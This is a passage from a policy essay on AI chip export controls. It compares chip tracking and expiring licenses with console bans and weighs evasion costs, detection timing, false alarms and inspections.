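Foster would probably need a new law for that. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under this clause, the act doesn't oblige manufacturers to install a kill switch, but they could still do so voluntarily. The group overstates the clause when it says that the act forbids kill switches.

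### Objections to tracking and remote shutdown

The semiconductor industry has opposed the Chip Security Act, and one common objection is that tracking chips can't be done. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips are built into devices that sit in servers, in data centers whose arrangements outsiders often can't see.

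This objection has become hard to sustain. Nvidia privately told Foster that the act's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 12, 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. Less than three weeks after that article appeared, Nvidia announced that it would impose location checks on some of its customers. The act also does not require real-time tracking, and a weekly check would be enough to detect that a large shipment had gone missing.

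Tech Policy Press makes a better point when it says that a chip's location means little without context. Knowing that a chip is in a server in Singapore does not reveal who is using it or for what. This supports combining location checks with inspections and rules on remote access. It would be a reason to reject the checks only if their supporters expected the checks alone to stop smuggling, and CSET clearly does not.

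Some legitimate buyers will also face extra requirements because of other people's smuggling. The salesman who spoke to Martin said that honest customers in Malaysia, who had already passed background checks, now faced another layer of compliance.

The Chinese government has raised a more serious charge, that Nvidia's chips could report their location and that someone could shut them down remotely. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sold in China. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a news report in which the regulator attributed the claim to unnamed American AI experts. Nvidia's answer, which the Center for AI Safety quotes, was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

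The published accusation gives no technical evidence. If the H20 had a shutdown feature, researchers could have inspected a chip and shown how it worked. American experts had discussed such features, as Petrie's 2024 paper shows, but as proposals for future chips or firmware. The regulator may have mistaken these proposals for existing features, or found it convenient to treat them that way.

The worry is much more reasonable when applied to the proposals. A location check of the kind CSET recommends reveals only roughly where a chip is and gives nobody control over it. With offline licensing, however, a regulator can shut down every chip that depends on its licenses by no longer issuing them, which Petrie presents as an advantage in an emergency. A hospital or bank in an allied country would have to trust the US government to keep renewing its licenses during a trade dispute. It would also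 have to trust the regulator to withstand cyberattacks, because an attacker who disabled the licensing system for longer than customers' spare licenses lasted could halt their computers without breaking into them.

Longer licenses and more spares would protect honest customers from an outage or a political dispute. With two spare one-year licenses, a data center could keep running through almost any such disruption. But a smuggler who obtained the same chips and licenses could use them for two years, by which time the chips would be well on their way to being obsolete.

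## Where the console comparison holds for AI chips and where it fails

Rohlf (2024) reviewed two proposals to govern AI through its hardware and found chip licensing conceptually very similar to DRM, the copy protection that media companies use on games and films. Rohlf did not discuss console bans. This section tests whether the comparison extends to them, and its premises and calculations are inferences from the console and chip records, except where a named author makes the point.

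Console makers could not stop owners from modifying their machines, but they could find many of the modified ones and refuse them a service. The argument is that regulators, who can't stop smugglers from diverting AI chips, should likewise find the diverted chips and refuse them something. This works only if owners need what the regulator can refuse, can't fake their chips' attestation, and would lose more from exclusion than they gain from evasion. Detection also has to come early enough to be useful, and its errors have to be tolerable.

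### What the regulator can withhold

A pirate who never goes online loses almost nothing from a ban, and a data center can likewise train a model without any outside connection. But a large cluster still needs things from outside, such as software updates and spare parts. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that enough chips fail in large clusters that operators have to replace some periodically. Nvidia could refuse to supply a cluster it knew was illegal.

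A smuggler who delivered 10,000 chips can probably deliver a few hundred spares. Software is even easier to get. If the same update works on every chip of a model, a banned buyer needs only one copy from an authorized user, which is also how pirated games spread. To have any leverage, the regulator has to withhold something that works on only one chip.

An expiring license fits this description because it is specific to one chip, which stops working without it. Reuters reported that Representative Foster originally planned to keep unlicensed chips from booting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill requiring a check for a valid license before a chip could connect.

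These rules could have very different effects. A chip that won't boot can't be used even offline. If "connect" refers to the internet, an unlicensed chip that can't connect could still work offline, like a banned Xbox 360. If it refers to other chips, the rule would stop an owner from building a cluster, which would prevent large training runs but leave each chip usable alone.

Forbidden customers who rent chips are in much the same position as banned players, because they need someone else's servers whenever they want to work. Cloud companies already suspend customers routinely. The weakness, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out, is that a customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country. Banned Xbox 360 owners could not switch to another provider of Xbox Live.

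Licensing also does nothing about chips that prohibited users already have, and the lock would take time to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built metering hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Petrie's firmware design would be faster. With either design, buyers would look for chips without the lock, and Rohlf argues that the lock offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has one.

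### Whether the owner can fake the answers

Some owners of banned Xbox 360s got back online by copying another console's certificate and private keys. Attestation keys can also be stolen from server processors. SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 university researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract these keys from Intel and AMD processors and use such keys to undermine Nvidia's protections. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack, repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

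That position is reasonable if the server is in a locked building and its operator is honest, but chip governance can't assume an honest operator. O'Gara and colleagues observe that designers have mostly tried to protect users from attackers, whereas here the users could be the attackers. Console makers have always assumed this, so in this respect their history is a better guide than that of cloud security. Their results are mixed, since the Xbox One's protection lasted twelve years and the Switch's about one.

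A stolen key could help a smuggler more than it helped a console pirate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who could read a chip's key could load it onto another chip elsewhere, which would then answer location checks in place of the first. When an Xbox 360 used an identity copied from another console, Microsoft could notice if both went online. But if a chip were smuggled into China while another chip in Malaysia used its key, only the one in Malaysia would answer checks, so there would be no duplicate to detect.

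The same key is less useful against a license, because the owner would have to defeat the check inside the chip. But a regulator might use location checks to decide whose licenses to renew. A false answer from Malaysia would then produce a genuine license, which the smuggler could forward to China.

Much then depends on whether an attack gets easier with repetition. Rohlf contrasts a software flaw shared by every chip, which an attacker would need to discover only once to defeat them all, with a design that makes the attacker extract a different secret from each chip using custom equipment. The Switch had a shared flaw. Ansari thinks that even a state could not plausibly probe or edit thousands of chips one by one, and worries more that it might plant a backdoor during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

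If an attack costs *F* to develop and *k* to carry out on each chip, its average cost over *n* chips is *F*/*n* + *k*. If *F* were $50 million, it would add $5,000 per chip for a buyer with 10,000 chips, but only about $111 if the buyer could spread it over 450,000, the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A large development cost is therefore weak protection against a large buyer, but a high *k* can still deter one because the buyer has to pay it for every chip.

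### What the buyer stands to lose

The deterrence model used for consoles also works for chips. In that model, an owner evades the rules if *B* > *c* + *pL*. For chips, *B* is the value of the chip's work to a forbidden buyer, *c* is the smuggler's price, *p* is the chance that the regulator cuts the chip off, and *L* is the value of the work the buyer then loses. Bloomberg reported, according to AI Frontiers, that smugglers moved more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months, an average of at most $37,500 each.

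If the regulator keeps only a denylist and the buyer trains offline, *L* is zero. The buyer is then in the same position as an offline pirate, and better detection makes no difference.

An expiring license can make *L* large. Suppose the smuggler charges $50,000 and a company expects $100,000 of work from the chip, spread evenly over four years. A state-backed buyer might value the same work at $200,000 because it also wants the military or strategic benefits. The table shows (*B* − *c*)/*L*, the probability of a cutoff at which the chip stops being worth its price.

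| Cutoff after | Company loses | Chance needed | State-backed buyer loses | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $93,750 | 53% | $187,500 | 80% |
| 1 year | $75,000 | 67% | $150,000 | 100% |
| 2 years | $50,000 | 100% | $100,000 | Can't deter |
| 3 years | $25,000 | Can't deter | $50,000 | Can't deter |

The values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Even a guaranteed cutoff deters nobody if it comes after the buyer has recovered the cost of the chip. The state-backed buyer in this example would pay $50,000 for a chip even if it knew the chip would stop working after 13 months.

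The service-ban model suits chip regulators better than console makers in one way, because a chip that is cut off is harder to replace. The owner of a banned Xbox 360 could buy another for about $200, which limited the loss. A buyer barred from purchasing AI chips can't legally replace one, and a second smuggled chip is as likely to be cut off as the first.

The loss also falls on the buyer, since the smuggler has already been paid. But buyers who know that chip licenses lapse would presumably offer less, as people did for banned Xbox 360s, which would cut the smuggler's profit.

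Ansari proposes that the hardware should be secure enough that getting around it costs companies and well-funded criminals more than complying, and that an attack by a state at least leaves evidence. The cost standard fits a customer trying to avoid reporting requirements, but not a forbidden buyer, who can't comply at all. Evidence of an attack does little against buyers who don't mind discovery, whom O'Gara and colleagues, following an earlier classification, describe as openly adversarial.

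Such buyers would have plenty to spend on an attack. By the numbers above, defeating the licenses on 10,000 chips would be worth up to $500 million to the company and $1.5 billion to the state-backed buyer. Rohlf expects attackers to invest significantly more in bypassing chip controls than anyone invests in jailbreaking an iPhone (removing its software restrictions). They would surely also invest more than console hackers did, since each console owner stood to gain only a few hundred dollars' worth of games. The Xbox One's twelve-year resistance to hobbyists is therefore only modest evidence that a chip would withstand an attack by a government.

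Nvidia disputes that the gain from diverting chips, *B*, is large. According to Bot Mutiny, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that diversion was "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power China already has at home, though the company has a commercial interest in avoiding further controls. If Chinese chips were a close substitute, *B* would be small and few people would pay a smuggler's markup. But C4ADS (2026) found that restricted chips continue to reach China by several routes, so some buyers evidently still think they are worth the trouble.

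### How late is too late

Microsoft could take its time detecting modified consoles, because a console it missed cost publishers some sales and could still be caught the following year. An AI cluster can finish its most important job in much less than a year, so detection that slow could come too late.

Smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data center, the researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer. If 10,000 chips each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, together they would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days. Above that amount of training, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Two spare 30-day licenses would allow two such runs. A year, the interval between Microsoft's announced bans of 2008 and 2009, would allow twelve.

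Stopping the chips after a model has been trained would not undo the training. The model is a file, which the owner can copy to other computers, including ones with unrestricted chips.

A late cutoff can still help. A run ten times as large would take the same cluster about 290 days, so a cutoff after 60 days would stop it a fifth of the way through. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses, and smuggling in that many takes time. The cutoff would also take away the chips the owner needs for later training runs and for serving the model to users.

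Detection can also help disrupt large smuggling rings and so reduce future diversion, which Feldgoise told Tavenner is the broad aim of enforcement. Speed is less important for this purpose, because a six-month-old lead may still reveal a route or a dishonest distributor. But it may also be useless, because the shell companies that relabel the chips and ship them to China often disappear, according to Transformer. Console makers did not have this problem, since they penalized the machine and did not need to find the person who had modified it.

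### What a mistake costs

A wrongly banned player temporarily loses online play and perhaps access to downloaded games. Microsoft compensated players it had banned by mistake in 2011 with three months of free service and $20 of store credit.

A mistaken shutdown is far more expensive for a data center than for a console owner. A $37,500 chip that lasts four years costs about $26 a day, so 10,000 idle chips waste about $257,000 a day. Microsoft wrongly banned consoles over twelve days because of a faulty test. A licensing fault that stopped 10,000 chips for as long would waste about $3 million in chip costs, not counting customers' losses.

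O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alerts could cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly failing in a given month, the chance that at least one of 10,000 chips does so is 63%. Operators can manage that, since they already replace broken chips. An error that affects all the chips at once is a greater danger. A server fault like the one that probably caused the Switch 2 bans of September 2026 could stop every chip whose license came up for renewal.

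The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what happens after a failed check. If the regulator only sends an inspector, a false alarm wastes a day of the inspector's time and some of the owner's. A regulator can therefore accept a much higher error rate in a location check that only leads to an inspection than in a test that shuts down the chip.

### What silence means

A denylist lets every device connect until somebody finds a reason to refuse it. An owner who keeps a device offline gives the maker no new reason to do so and loses only the online service. With an expiring license, by contrast, the chip stops working unless somebody renews its permission, so the owner has to keep requesting renewal.

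| Situation | Denylist | Expiring license |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows about the diversion | Service refused, but the device still works offline | Device stops when its licenses run out |
| Nobody has noticed the diversion | Device keeps working and gets service | Device works as long as the regulator keeps renewing |
| Owner goes silent | Device still works offline | Device stops when its licenses run out |
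| Regulator's server fails | Device still works offline | Device stops when its licenses run out |

A license that must be renewed prevents chip owners from avoiding enforcement by staying offline, as console pirates did. But the license also expires if the regulator's server fails, because the chip receives no renewal in either case and has no way to detect the cause.

If a chip can run for 60 days without a renewal, counting its spare licenses, hardly any outage would stop an honest data center, but a smuggler could finish the 29-day training run twice. Shortening that period to a week would limit the smuggler to about a quarter of the run, but an eight-day outage could then halt every licensed chip in the world.

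Slowing the chip instead of stopping it doesn't improve the tradeoff much. Ansari describes a proposal under which an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. The 29-day run would then take almost eight years, but the chip would also be nearly useless to an honest owner. At 50%, the honest owner could keep important services running, but the smuggler would finish in 58 days.

A regulator could instead set *T* separately for each owner. A data center that inspectors visit regularly might get a year of spare licenses, while an unknown reseller might get a week. An outage would then do less harm to the owners the regulator had least reason to suspect, but smugglers would try to divert chips from those trusted sites.

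Several organizations could also share responsibility for issuing licenses. Suppose there are five, each unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. If a chip needs signatures from all five, it can't renew about 4.9% of the time, which is worse than relying on one. If any three are enough, it can't renew only about 0.001% of the time. In a related idea, several parties would have to approve a training run before it began. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among that idea's unsolved problems.

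Deliberate refusals are harder to handle than independent failures. A government might refuse to sign on purpose, and its allies might join it. Buyers already worry about this with other American technology. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered purchases of the F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concerns about US control through its software. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, works with its members' consent and cannot switch off their reactors remotely. Console makers, by contrast, did not need their customers' governments to accept the bans.

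Location checks fall between the two systems because the regulator can choose how to treat a late or missing reply without changing the technical test. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that an owner who deliberately delayed a chip's replies would look suspicious. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a restricted country whenever its reply fails to rule that out. Owners would then gain nothing by stalling, but they would also bear the consequences when a congested network delays a reply.

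CSIS objects that a missing signal doesn't reliably mean that a chip has been diverted, partly because the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. This is a strong objection to automatically shutting down chips that don't send a signal, but a much weaker one to asking their owners for an explanation. An owner could register an isolated site in advance and let inspectors count the chips there, so that a missing signal would count as a failure only if it was unexplained.

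### Where chips are easier

Microsoft had to judge millions of consoles in private homes. High-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues, and most of the ones that matter are kept together in large numbers. If all 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate had traveled in shipments of 10,000, they would have gone to 45 sites. The real number is higher because some shipments are tiny, but it must be far below the number of homes with a modified Xbox 360.

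Unlike a console, a large site also gives off enough heat to make it hard to hide. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, though power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

Above all, people can inspect AI chips in person. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, though labor-intensive and no substitute for continuous monitoring. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia will send inspectors to overseas cloud providers and require them to use its monitoring software. Martin reported that Nvidia is also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence.

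Inspections would let a regulator measure how often it flags chips wrongly, which Microsoft could hardly do with consoles. Suppose the regulator inspected 400 flagged chips, chosen at random from sites it could visit, and found 100 of them where they should be. About a quarter of its flags at those sites would be wrong, give or take four percentage points. The regulator could then adjust the test before attaching a harsher penalty to it. To check 400 flagged consoles, a console maker would have had to ask their owners, most of whom had reason to lie.

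Investigators can also track a suspicious shipment instead of blocking it. US authorities hid trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers to build cases against suspected smugglers, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). This would not be worth the effort for a $200 console, but a server full of AI chips can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

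These advantages are mostly lost in a country that won't cooperate. American inspectors can't enter a data center in China to check whether a chip that has stopped reporting is there. If it was supposed to be in Malaysia, they can visit that site, confirm that the chip is missing, and ask who sold it, but they have to get there before the company that rented the building disappears.
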